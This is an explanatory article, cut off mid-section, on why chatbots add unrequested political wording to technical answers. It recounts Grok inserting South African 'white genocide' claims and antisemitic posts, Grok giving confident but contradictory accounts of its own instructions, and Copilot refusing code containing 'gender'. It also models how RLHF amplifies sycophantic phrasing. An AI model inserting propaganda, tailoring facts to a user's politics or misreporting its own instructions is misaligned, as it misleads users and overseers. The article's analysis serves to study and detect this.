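# Unprompted political language in chatbots' technical answers: cases, causes and detection

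## What counts as unprompted political language in a technical answer

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, computer systems that produce text by predicting it a small piece at a time. People ask them many technical questions, such as why a program crashes, what dose of a medicine is usual, or how much weight a shelf will hold. A technical answer is a reply to a scientific, engineering, coding, medical or plainly factual question for which specialists have a standard of correctness. Unprompted political language is political or ideological content or wording that the user did not request and a correct answer does not require. It can lean left or right, or repeat a government's official line.

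The definition excludes replies to openly political questions and partisan essays that the user requested. Most measurements, however, concern answers to political questions, and there is little direct evidence on technical answers. A model that leans one way when asked about abortion may or may not show that lean when asked about concrete.

### How developers build and run a chatbot

Political wording can get into a reply at several points between the first training run and the moment of the answer.

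In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the model to improve its predictions. The collection includes textbooks, press releases and forum arguments, and the model learns the vocabulary of all of them. After pretraining, the model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions.

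Developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to answer, training it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The model also learns the writers' habits. If the writers often end with a remark about social responsibility, the model will tend to do the same.

Developers then collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a human or a model judged better. They use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot's model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the highly scored kind more likely. This stage can produce political wording that no rater wanted if answers containing that kind of phrase score even slightly higher, for whatever reason. Written principles can also shape training. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement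 of the values it wants in its model, plays a crucial role in the process.

The system prompt and memory can also change the reply after training has ended. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer or operator (the business that builds a product on the model) that the model reads before the user's message. Users usually don't see it, and one sentence in it can alter the wording of every answer the product gives, without retraining. Memory is what the product has kept from a user's earlier conversations and supplies to the model along with the new question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts memory and users' custom instructions as parts of the product, separate from the model. The model may therefore receive different text when two people type the same question, and anyone who sees only a screenshot of the question and answer cannot tell which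 stage an odd phrase came from.

### Four forms of it, on one invented question

Suppose a user asks, "My refrigerator draws 150 watts on average. How large a battery would carry it through a 12-hour power cut, and would a petrol generator be cheaper?" This question and all the replies that follow are invented.

A sound reply starts with the energy needed, which is 150 watts × 12 hours = 1,800 watt-hours. If the inverter (the device that turns battery current into household current) passes on 90% of the energy and the owner wants to use only 80% of the battery's capacity, the battery must hold 1,800 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = 2,500 watt-hours. The reply also covers cost and safety. A small generator is often cheaper to buy but more expensive to run, so which option costs less depends on how often the power fails. A generator must stay outdoors because its exhaust contains carbon monoxide.

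The crudest fault is insertion, where a chatbot adds an unrelated political topic to its reply. It might give the correct figure, then add a paragraph on immigration or praise the government for managing the grid wisely. Grok did something similar in May 2025, when it steered replies on unrelated subjects to South African racial politics. Insertions are easy to spot because nothing in the question leads to them.

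Loaded wording is less obvious. The reply gives 2,500 watt-hours but also calls the battery "a first step towards energy justice", or says it will "free you from the climate bureaucrats' grid". Milder versions use fashionable vocabulary, such as "an inclusive, community-centred storage solution". The number is right in every case, and removing the phrase would lose no technical content. People will disagree about particular words, though, because some readers will see an ordinary term where others see a slogan.

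A reply with slanted selection leaves out facts that weigh against its recommendation. It might list a generator's fumes, noise and fuel bills, omit the battery's purchase price, and recommend the battery. Or it might stress the price and fire risk of batteries, omit the generator's carbon monoxide, and recommend the generator. Every sentence in such a reply may be true and free of political words. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point, warning of one-sided framing and selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct". Its evaluation also includes everyday questions that "may appear apolitical" but can still draw a slanted reply. Those are social and cultural questions, such as "Are young moms happy?", so they lend the idea some support but don't show whether technical questions also draw slanted replies.

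Not every tilt is political. A reply might favour batteries because the pretraining text contains more recent articles about batteries. To call the tilt political, an observer would have to show that it follows a political line across many questions.

The last form is uneven quality, where the answer gets worse or better when the prompt contains a political word. In this version of the example, the user mentions that the refrigerator is in a certain party's campaign office, and the reply now ignores the losses and recommends a battery of 1,800 watt-hours, which would reach its 80% limit in under nine hours. This form stretches the definition, since the political word came from the user and the answer contains no political language. It belongs with the others because the word had no bearing on the size of the battery. An observer can detect it only with matched prompts, which are identical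 except for one feature, so that a difference in the answers can be attributed to that feature.

### The relevance test

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether a competent specialist who knew nothing of the asker's politics would need to include the sentence. A sentence should count as needed if the answer would be wrong, incomplete, unsafe or hard to use without it. The carbon monoxide warning passes this test, but "energy justice" doesn't. A note that a tax credit covers part of the battery's price would also pass, even though tax credits are government policy, because the user asked which option was cheaper.

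The condition about the asker's politics rules out tailoring the answer to the asker's views, because a specialist who doesn't know how the customer votes has no reason to use one side's vocabulary.

To detect loaded wording, a reader has to apply the test to single words or phrases. To detect slanted selection, they have to reverse it and look for sentences that the specialist would have needed but the reply lacks. The test helps little with uneven quality, because each reply may look unremarkable alone. Its deeper weakness is that it relies on the specialist, and specialists have their own politics and fashions.

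### A hard case: race and kidney function

In medicine, social content can be part of the technical answer. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually use an equation to estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Charles, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, write that the recommended equation contained a race term for over two decades because data suggested that American adults with African ancestry had consistently higher creatinine levels. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the term raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% in one common equation (MDRD) and 15.9%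 in the other (CKD-EPI).

A rise of that size can change a patient's diagnosis. A hypothetical patient whose CKD-EPI estimate is 55 without the race term would have an estimate of 55 × 1.159, or about 64, with it. An estimate below 60 counts as stage 3 kidney disease or worse, so whether the same blood sample meets that threshold depends on what someone entered under "race".

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the task force considered 26 approaches and recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the new 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, which has no race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* sets out the task force's criteria, which included agreement with directly measured kidney function,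 consequences for clinical care, patient-centredness and practical matters such as the availability of tests.

Suppose a laboratory manager asks a chatbot which creatinine equation to use and how to switch. A reply that avoided the subject of race to stay neutral would be a bad one, because the manager needs to know how the equations differ on race, whatever anyone's politics. Without that explanation, the manager might think that switching only means deleting the race term from the old equation, when the new equation also has a revised intercept and revised coefficients for age, sex and creatinine. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that deleting the race term without those revisions leads to a greater systematic underestimate of kidney function among Black adults. In *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*,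 deleting only the race term from the older CKD-EPI equation raises the share of Black US adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, about 981,000 more people.

Vocabulary is harder to settle, because medical authors writing about the same equations differ in tone. The comparison of the three equations explains the change by stating that race is a social and political construct and not a biological one, and then discusses the coefficients. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes race-based algorithms as "unscientific, unethical, and even rooted in racism".

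What the answer needs therefore depends on what the user asked. The manager choosing an equation needs only the coefficients and the warning about deletion, not a moral judgment of the old equation. If a student asks why the profession dropped the term, the moral argument is part of the history, and a good answer attributes it to the people who made it. A reply goes beyond either question if it adopts the strong language as its own or calls the new equation a surrender to activists. A filter that flagged every use of "race" would wrongly flag the answer to the manager.

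The case also suggests an innocent cause of political wording. A model trained on many of the more outspoken papers could reproduce their vocabulary simply by writing as specialists do.

### Sycophancy and "framing drift"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that the user or rater is likely to approve of, at the expense of accuracy. It probably explains some political language, as when a user announces a party loyalty and gets a reply in that party's vocabulary. But the refrigerator question contains no political cue, so sycophancy toward this particular user can't explain why "energy justice" appeared in the answer. In OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, amplifying the user's stance is only one of five kinds of fault.

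The explanation could still be right in two ways. The model may have taken a cue from memory, in which case the question only looked neutral. Or it may have learned during training what raters in general like, in which case the wording should be much the same for every user. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to ask the question again with memory off, and then on behalf of users with different declared politics. If the phrase still appears with memory off and for users of each political position, agreement with the individual user is ruled out, and the remaining possible causes are the raters' tastes, the pretraining text, the example answers and the system prompt.

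Framing is the choice of words, emphasis and context a writer uses to present facts. "Framing drift" can describe an answer whose framing moves away from what the question requires, but it is not an established technical term. Relevant research is more likely to appear under "political bias", "slant" or "sycophancy". The word "drift" is also slightly misleading because it suggests that the model has changed over time, which need not be the case.

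### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and kept the requirement of objectivity. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. The rule also applies to memory, and Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which users who have called themselves committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments on a Supreme Court decision, unless they have explicitly requested a partisan view.

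OpenAI had explained in March 2026 that some defaults, such as tone, may shift with hints from the user, while truthfulness and objectivity may change only on explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Judging by *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the two versions by the commentator thezvi, the October rewrite kept this difference in strength. It is unclear which rule covers loaded wording such as "energy justice". A hint from the user is enough to permit the term if it counts as tone, but not if it counts as a matter of objectivity, which requires an explicit request.

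The March post's example of moralising involves a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer opens with ethical questions the founder should consider first. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this doesn't bind other businesses that build on its models.

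Anthropic asks Claude to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do, and to "adopt neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible". The kidney equation can be described neutrally by its name and year. The constitution places these rules under political and social topics, which don't include a question about a battery. However, its more general instruction against padding and excessive caveats would still apply to an inserted paragraph. Anthropic also lets operators change the political defaults within limits. A reply can therefore follow the developer's rules and still surprise the user with politics. Such language still counts as unprompted because the definition depends on the question the user asked.

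Both companies present these texts as aims that their models don't fully meet. OpenAI's reasons include that training can inadvertently teach behaviour contrary to the Model Spec, that it can never cover every situation, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The last reason applies directly to technical answers, because a developer who trained and tested objectivity mainly on questions about immigration and abortion would have little assurance about how the model answers a question about a refrigerator.

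## Reported cases in deployed chatbots

The best-known cases come from Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users tag the bot under a post and it replies in public, so anyone can read and copy an odd answer. Some cases have been checked more thoroughly than others. A case is "reproduced" if someone other than the original user got the same behaviour by asking again, and "reported" if an established news organisation or university published the reply or the finding. The weakest cases rest on a screenshot or a user's word. These grades cover only what the chatbot produced, because the cause of a genuine reply can still be poorly explained.

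### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, the account of a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* quotes the reply, which gave Henderson a WAR of about 6.5 for the season (wins above replacement, an estimate of how many more games a team wins with a player than with a substitute). The reply then discussed murders of white farmers in South Africa, the song "Kill the Boer" and the claim that a "white genocide" is under way there. The WAR figure was also doubtful, since the season was about seven weeks old and an excellent player reaches 6.5 in a full one.

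Another user asked whether a figure for the pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate, and the reply discussed South Africa without mentioning baseball (Czopek, 2025, *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). VentureBeat describes a screenshot, posted by the investor Sheel Mohnot, of an answer about the cost of switching enterprise software that changes subject halfway through. Fortune (2025) found the same pattern in replies about images of scenery. These were plain factual or business questions, so the incident is direct evidence about technical answers in the broad sense, though none was scientific.

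Aric Toler, the New York Times journalist who first documented the behaviour, posted four chatbot replies that were variations on one paragraph. The hedged paragraph gave the number of farm murders, said broader evidence pointed to ordinary crime, and ended with "Nuance matters here." Other replies called the genocide claim unsupported. The inserted text therefore didn't simply side with Musk, who has promoted the claim. It was still unprompted political language, because someone who wants a player's statistics doesn't need either side of that argument.

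CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that its journalists duplicated Grok's responses using several accounts on X. The only prompt it quotes asked whether someone had programmed Grok to discuss "white genocide", which could itself prompt a reply about South Africa, so the test only partially reproduced the unprompted behaviour. Nobody can repeat the test, because the behaviour stopped within hours and, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, many of the replies were deleted.

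xAI explained itself late on Thursday. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds xAI's admission that the change had got round its review process. The company did not say who was responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspects Musk but concedes that it has no proof. The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that each of hundreds of roadside crosses stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had told users that the monument commemorates farmers of any race. As Gizmodo admits, an employee hoping to please Musk would fit the same facts.

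Before xAI commented, 404 Media asked two computer scientists to guess the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought it was probably the system prompt, because a more careful change to the model itself would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but said that botched fine-tuning could have made the model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere, or that someone could have deliberately amplified a concept inside the model. Anthropic did the latter in 2024 with a demonstration version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything.

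The bridge example weakens Guzdial's argument from relevance, since a change inside a model can evidently affect unrelated answers. His argument from speed is stronger, because an operator can add a sentence to a prompt and remove it within minutes, which fits behaviour that began and ended within a day. Together with xAI's statement, this makes the system prompt a well-supported cause. The claim that the change was unauthorised is less well supported, because xAI is its only source. The company had offered a similar excuse in February 2025. After users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, an xAI engineer blamed a recent hire from OpenAI.

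### Why Grok's account of its own instructions is weak evidence

Many people asked Grok what had happened. On Wednesday, its answer to one user was that xAI had instructed it to treat "white genocide" as real and racially motivated. By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". The two answers are hard to reconcile, but both were worded with the same confidence.

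A chatbot answers questions about its instructions the same way it answers other questions, by producing likely text. It can sometimes copy the real wording from its system prompt, but a user cannot tell whether the wording is real or made up.

Grok could also draw on other people's theories about its behaviour. In the reply that VentureBeat quotes, Grok cites a post by an X user, a Wikipedia article and a news page to support its account of a hidden instruction. It would not have needed these sources if it had merely been repeating its instructions. The reply that CNBC received on Wednesday likewise cited X posts and press reports about the strange behaviour as evidence that someone had adjusted Grok. A journalist who quoted such a reply to confirm the rumours might therefore only have been repeating them.

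The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the altered prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the text called for broad scepticism of "mainstream narratives", and suggests that this could explain why Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll on 15 May. That explanation depends on wording that only Grok supplied. xAI's statement confirmed that an instruction on a political topic had existed but did not quote it.

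xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A published prompt is much better evidence than an interview with the bot, though it doesn't cover everything that shapes an answer. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, even though xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Further training could have that effect, and so could other controls outside the prompt.

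### Grok on climate science

In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, an E&E News article reprinted by Scientific American, Grok gave findings from the US agencies NASA and NOAA and then countered them with claims from people who play down the danger. The reply was on topic, and the complaint was about the inclusion of those claims.

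An E&E News reporter asked Grok the question three more times over several days. Grok first answered that climate change is a serious threat but that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". Its second answer included a complaint about "extreme rhetoric on both sides". Its third was that the planet would endure and that farming, infrastructure and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, which many scientists would accept, according to the article. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both answered yes.

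Dessler based his judgment on a comparison of that reply with those of other chatbots and earlier versions of Grok, and he gave no figure for how often Grok misleads. The article also cites Théo Alves Da Costa, an engineer who heads the French nonprofit Data for Good, who said that Grok produced misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did. The article doesn't include his questions or his standard for "misleading", so the 10% could describe ordinary questions or questions written to provoke errors.

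This case is less clear-cut than the baseball one. Scientists can measure warming, but whether a threat is "urgent" is partly a matter of judgment, and a specialist might reasonably bring up adaptation and cost. Grok cited Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adapting is cheaper than drastic cuts in emissions, which is a disputed position in economics, not a denial of the physics. The remark about rhetoric on both sides is harder to defend, because nobody had asked about rhetoric. Alves Da Costa's examples are worse, because they include appeals to solar cycles and conspiracy stories about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which specialists have a settled answer.

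The evidence for the cause is weak. The reporter asked Grok about its change of tone and got the answer that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views such as climate scepticism. This is again Grok's account of itself, and xAI did not respond to the reporter. Dessler, quoted in Branch's *What We're Up Against*, speculated that Grok 3 "was specifically programmed" to give a both-sides response. A deliberate change is plausible because Musk had publicly promised to rid Grok of liberal ideas, but neither article provides an instruction or a training example as evidence.

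Later observations of Grok on climate are mixed. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who follows Grok's replies to arguments on X, calls it "surprisingly consistent" in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution (*Consensus machines*, 2025). This is his impression from reading many exchanges, without a count. At about the same time, the campaign group Global Witness questioned three chatbots as two invented users, one with conventional scientific beliefs and one with more conspiratorial ones, in a test recorded by the AI Incident Database. Neither user had said anything about climate. Grok gave the conventional user sound information and gave the other user conspiracy claims. If Grok picks up such cues in ordinary use, two honest observers could form opposite impressions of it.

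### Two corrections that overshot

In the summer of 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. Over the weekend of 4 July xAI added instructions to the published system prompt for Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The second instruction, as Hausfather quotes it, required such claims to be well substantiated.

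On 8 July, Czopek reports, Grok wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. It named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says that xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day. The company also took the bot offline temporarily.

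These answers came in a non-technical exchange, which began with a troll account's post about children who had died in a flood in Texas. Another user then asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem. The case is useful mainly because it suggests possible causes. Hausfather argues that writing which calls itself politically incorrect is often racist or antisemitic, so a prompt containing that phrase makes a model more likely to produce such material. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

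Musk gave a different explanation, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", or in effect sycophantic. On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed a code update that, for 16 hours, had made the bot prone to echo the X posts it was answering, including extremist ones. All these explanations could be partly true. The new lines were added to the prompt shortly before the posts appeared, and one was removed on the day of the posts, which suggests that the prompt contributed. To measure how much, someone would have to run the same posts through the same model with and without those lines.

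In February 2024, users of Gemini's image generator asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and received some that showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended the generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The case involved images rather than text, but the requests called for historical accuracy, and tuning for a social aim that users hadn't mentioned made some of the results inaccurate.

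### Coding assistants that go silent

Complaints about coding assistants concern missing output more than added language. In an undated discussion thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users report that GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, stops making suggestions when a file contains the word "gender" or "sex". Both words are common in data work. For example, the Titanic passenger list that many data science beginners practise on has a "Sex" column. One user, who worked in the fashion industry, called such categories "entirely apolitical".

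NYU's *Banned* describes a mechanism that could produce this. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found that Copilot had a list of 1,170 words that it would neither respond to nor produce. The list stored each word as a hash, a code computed from the word, so a researcher has to guess a word and check whether its hash is on the list. The words included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". NYU's account doesn't mention "gender" or "sex", so the list is only a likely explanation for the thread.

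Some users in the thread attributed the silence to ideology, and one blamed an "American bias". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. A filter that blocks both "Israel" and "Palestine" doesn't promote either side, but it is still an example of uneven quality. In a related case, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, though the fault was in the code rather than in any official slogan.

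Replacing "whitelist" with "allowlist" without being asked would be closer to loaded wording. Even that would be hard to judge from a single example, because many software projects' style guides now require "allowlist" and the model may only be following them.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

| Date | Request | What came back | Cause claimed | Proof offered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
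| 14 May 2025 | A baseball player's statistics | A figure, then "white genocide" in South Africa | Unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (xAI) | Full reply in 404 Media; xAI's statement | Reported; partly reproduced by CNBC |
| 14 May 2025 | A pitcher's salary | South Africa only | The same | Reply in Czopek and Platformer; xAI's statement | Reported |
| 14 May 2025 | Cost of switching enterprise software | A relevant opening, then South Africa | The same | Screenshot in VentureBeat; xAI's statement | Screenshot only |
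| May 2025 | Whether climate change is an urgent threat | Official findings set against claims that play down the danger | Push for political neutrality (Grok's own account) | Replies to Dessler and to a reporter in Scientific American | Reproduced |
| 8 July 2025 | Provocative posts on X | Antisemitic claims and praise of Hitler | New prompt lines (outside experts); excessive compliance (Musk) | Screenshots of deleted posts; published prompt | Reported |
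| February 2024 | Pictures of German soldiers from 1943 | Soldiers of several races | Tuning for diversity without regard to context (Google) | Google's public explanation | Reported |
| Undated | Completion of code containing "gender" or "sex" | No suggestions | Word filter (users) | Complaints in a GitHub thread | Users' word only |
| Undated | Code or text containing listed political words | No response | Wish to avoid offence or embarrassment (Dolan-Gavitt) | Coded word list, in NYU | Reported |

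The May incident shows that a deployed chatbot can put politics into a plain factual answer, and xAI's statement broadly explains how that happened. But none of these cases involves loaded vocabulary in an otherwise sound scientific or engineering answer.

That gap is weak evidence of how common such vocabulary is. Grok's replies on X are public, while most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are seen only by the user. If a chatbot adds an unrequested social caveat to a biology answer, or a Chinese model puts a party slogan into advice about a bridge, the public hears of it only when the user notices and posts it. Slanted selection of facts is even less likely to be reported, because an answer that omits a fact may contain nothing that looks odd. The reported cases also come without a count of ordinary answers. For example, nobody outside xAI knows how many baseball questions Grok answered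 normally on 14 May.

The cases are also a poor guide to the overall direction of political wording. Five of the eight rows concern Grok, whose mistakes make news because its owner announces political aims for it. Even Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer, and the Gemini case leans the other way. Estimating frequency or direction requires questions chosen before seeing the answers.

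## How training could produce political wording nobody asked for

Suppose a chatbot sizes the refrigerator's battery correctly and then calls it "a first step towards energy justice". The phrase may have appeared near mentions of batteries in the pretraining text, or in the example answers that the model learned to imitate. A reward model may have scored it slightly higher than plainer wording. The chatbot may have guessed at the user's politics, or its system prompt may have included an instruction to write that way. Two or three of these causes can act together, but each leads to different predictions, so an evaluator can test them separately. These explanations apply to any wording, but the relevant measurements come mostly from political questions and statements, and none concerns loaded vocabulary in technical answers.

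### Associations from pretraining

If, to take an invented figure, 3 in 100 pretraining pages about home batteries go on to mention energy justice, a model that has learned those pages well will mention it in roughly 3 of 100 continuations, even if it has no opinion about energy policy.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four pretraining collections and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the documents were political, with 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Left-leaning documents typically covered subjects such as renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones covered taxation, markets and gun laws. The same model may therefore associate a question about batteries more closely with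 left-wing vocabulary and a question about tax software more closely with right-wing vocabulary. The sample left out the collections of code and mathematics, so it is weak evidence about the text from which a model learns to fix a program.

If association is the cause, the political wording should vary with the subject of the question. It should also appear in the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any further training.

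### Imitation of example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-word training on a much smaller set of texts, so a few thousand examples can give a model a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data (everything the developer used after pretraining). A model could pick up political wording in a similar way if many of its example answers about home energy came from a campaigning charity's advice pages.

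OLMo 3 is a model with published training data. Ceron and colleagues classed about 2.6% of the documents in its fine-tuning set as political, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A developer who suspects that a model is imitating a phrase from its fine-tuning examples can search them for the phrase, remove the examples that contain it and retrain. If imitation is the cause, the phrase should be rare in the base model's output and common straight after fine-tuning, before any reward training.

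### A reward for the phrase

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scored answer about a 55% chance. Developers work backwards from raters' recorded choices, adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as likely as possible, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). If two answers are otherwise equal, raters might pick the version with "energy justice" 55 times in 100. Nobody would notice such a slight preference in a single rater, but the reward model would learn to add about 0.2 to an answer's score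 for the phrase.

The raters' reasons needn't be political. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), summarising this research, adds that they do so even when the answers are equally correct. Raters may therefore favour a stock phrase from the environmental press because it is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that LLM graders similarly favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

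However, a phrase that wins in most kinds of comparison is not guaranteed a higher reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the average gap in reward follows the average log-odds of winning, which gives heavy defeats more weight than narrow wins. The paper's theorem concerns answers that agree with a user, but the arithmetic is the same for a phrase. Suppose a phrase wins 55% of the time in nine of ten equally common kinds of comparison, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where it looks absurd. The log-odds are about 0.2 in each of the nine and −2.9 in the tenth. Their average is −0.11, so the phrase loses reward overall.

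Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards higher reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the answers have moved from the old ones. The best possible result multiplies the starting probability of each answer y to a question x by exp(r/β) and then rescales:

new P(y given x) = starting P(y given x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

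Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities for question x add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty. Shapira and colleagues use the reciprocal of this constant, so in their paper a large β means strong pressure. The formula is older than chatbots, and physicists know the same distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

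Suppose that "energy justice" occurs in 1% of the starting model's answers, that a 55–45 preference among raters gives it 0.2 extra reward, that it makes no other difference, and that β is 0.1. Training raises the phrase's probability until a further small increase would add as much penalty as reward. Per unit of probability, the added penalty is β times the rise in the phrase's log-odds so far, and the added reward is 0.2, so the log-odds rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2. This multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, taking them from 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, to 0.0746. The phrase then occurs in about 6.9% of answers, or one in fourteen.

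The result depends heavily on β. The phrase's rate is 2.7% with β at 0.2 and 36% with β at 0.05. Repeated training also raises the rate. If the developer starts another round from the new model with the same bonus, the rate rises from 6.9% to 36%, and a third round raises it to 80%.

The starting probability matters too. Reward training can't make a phrase more likely if the starting model never produces it, so the phrase must first come from pretraining or the example answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward training changes little where the starting model is already confident. The same bonus would lift a wrong battery size from 0.1% to only 0.7%, but it would lift one of two equally likely wordings from 50% to 88%. This may be how a technical answer keeps its correct number while its vocabulary shifts.

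All these figures describe a perfect optimum, which real training only approximates.

### Why a bonus in one setting can spread to others

The formula treats every question separately, because each has its own Z(x). If the bonus applies only when the user has switched on a "community adviser" personality, the phrase rises to 6.9% with the personality on. With it off, the bonus is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the phrase stays at 1%, however large the bonus is in the other setting. The formula therefore can't explain a habit that appears where nobody rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports such a case, in which rewards for one ChatGPT personality led to mentions of goblins elsewhere.

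One further cause is that a model uses the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for every question. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for a simplified case. After one small training step on question x with answer y, the log-probabilities of the possible answers to a different question x′ change by approximately

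−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

η is the size of the step, and G measures how far the model's output was from the training target. K measures how strongly the two questions depend on the same parameters, and A converts the result into log-probabilities. If K is near zero, the phrase doesn't spread from one question to the other. K is probably large for the battery question with the personality on and the same question with it off, because they share nearly all their words. The phrase should spread between these two first, and to a question about French verbs much later, if at all.

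The penalty for diverging from the starting model gives only partial protection. Training applies it only to questions in the training set, so nothing in the objective discourages the phrase on other questions. *RLVF* (2024) proposes a method for learning from verbal feedback without this kind of overgeneralisation.

Political wording can also spread when developers train a new model on answers that an older one wrote, as they often do. If 6.9% of those answers contain "energy justice", and no record remains of which personality produced them, the new model learns the phrase as ordinary style. This kind of spread should appear only in a model trained on the older model's answers, whereas spread through shared parameters should appear during the reward training itself.

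### Pleasing the user and pleasing the rater

The difference between a phrase that raters in general like and sycophancy towards one user is easier to see with the reward split into parts:

reward = quality + b × (the phrase is present) + c × (the phrase fits the politics the user has shown)

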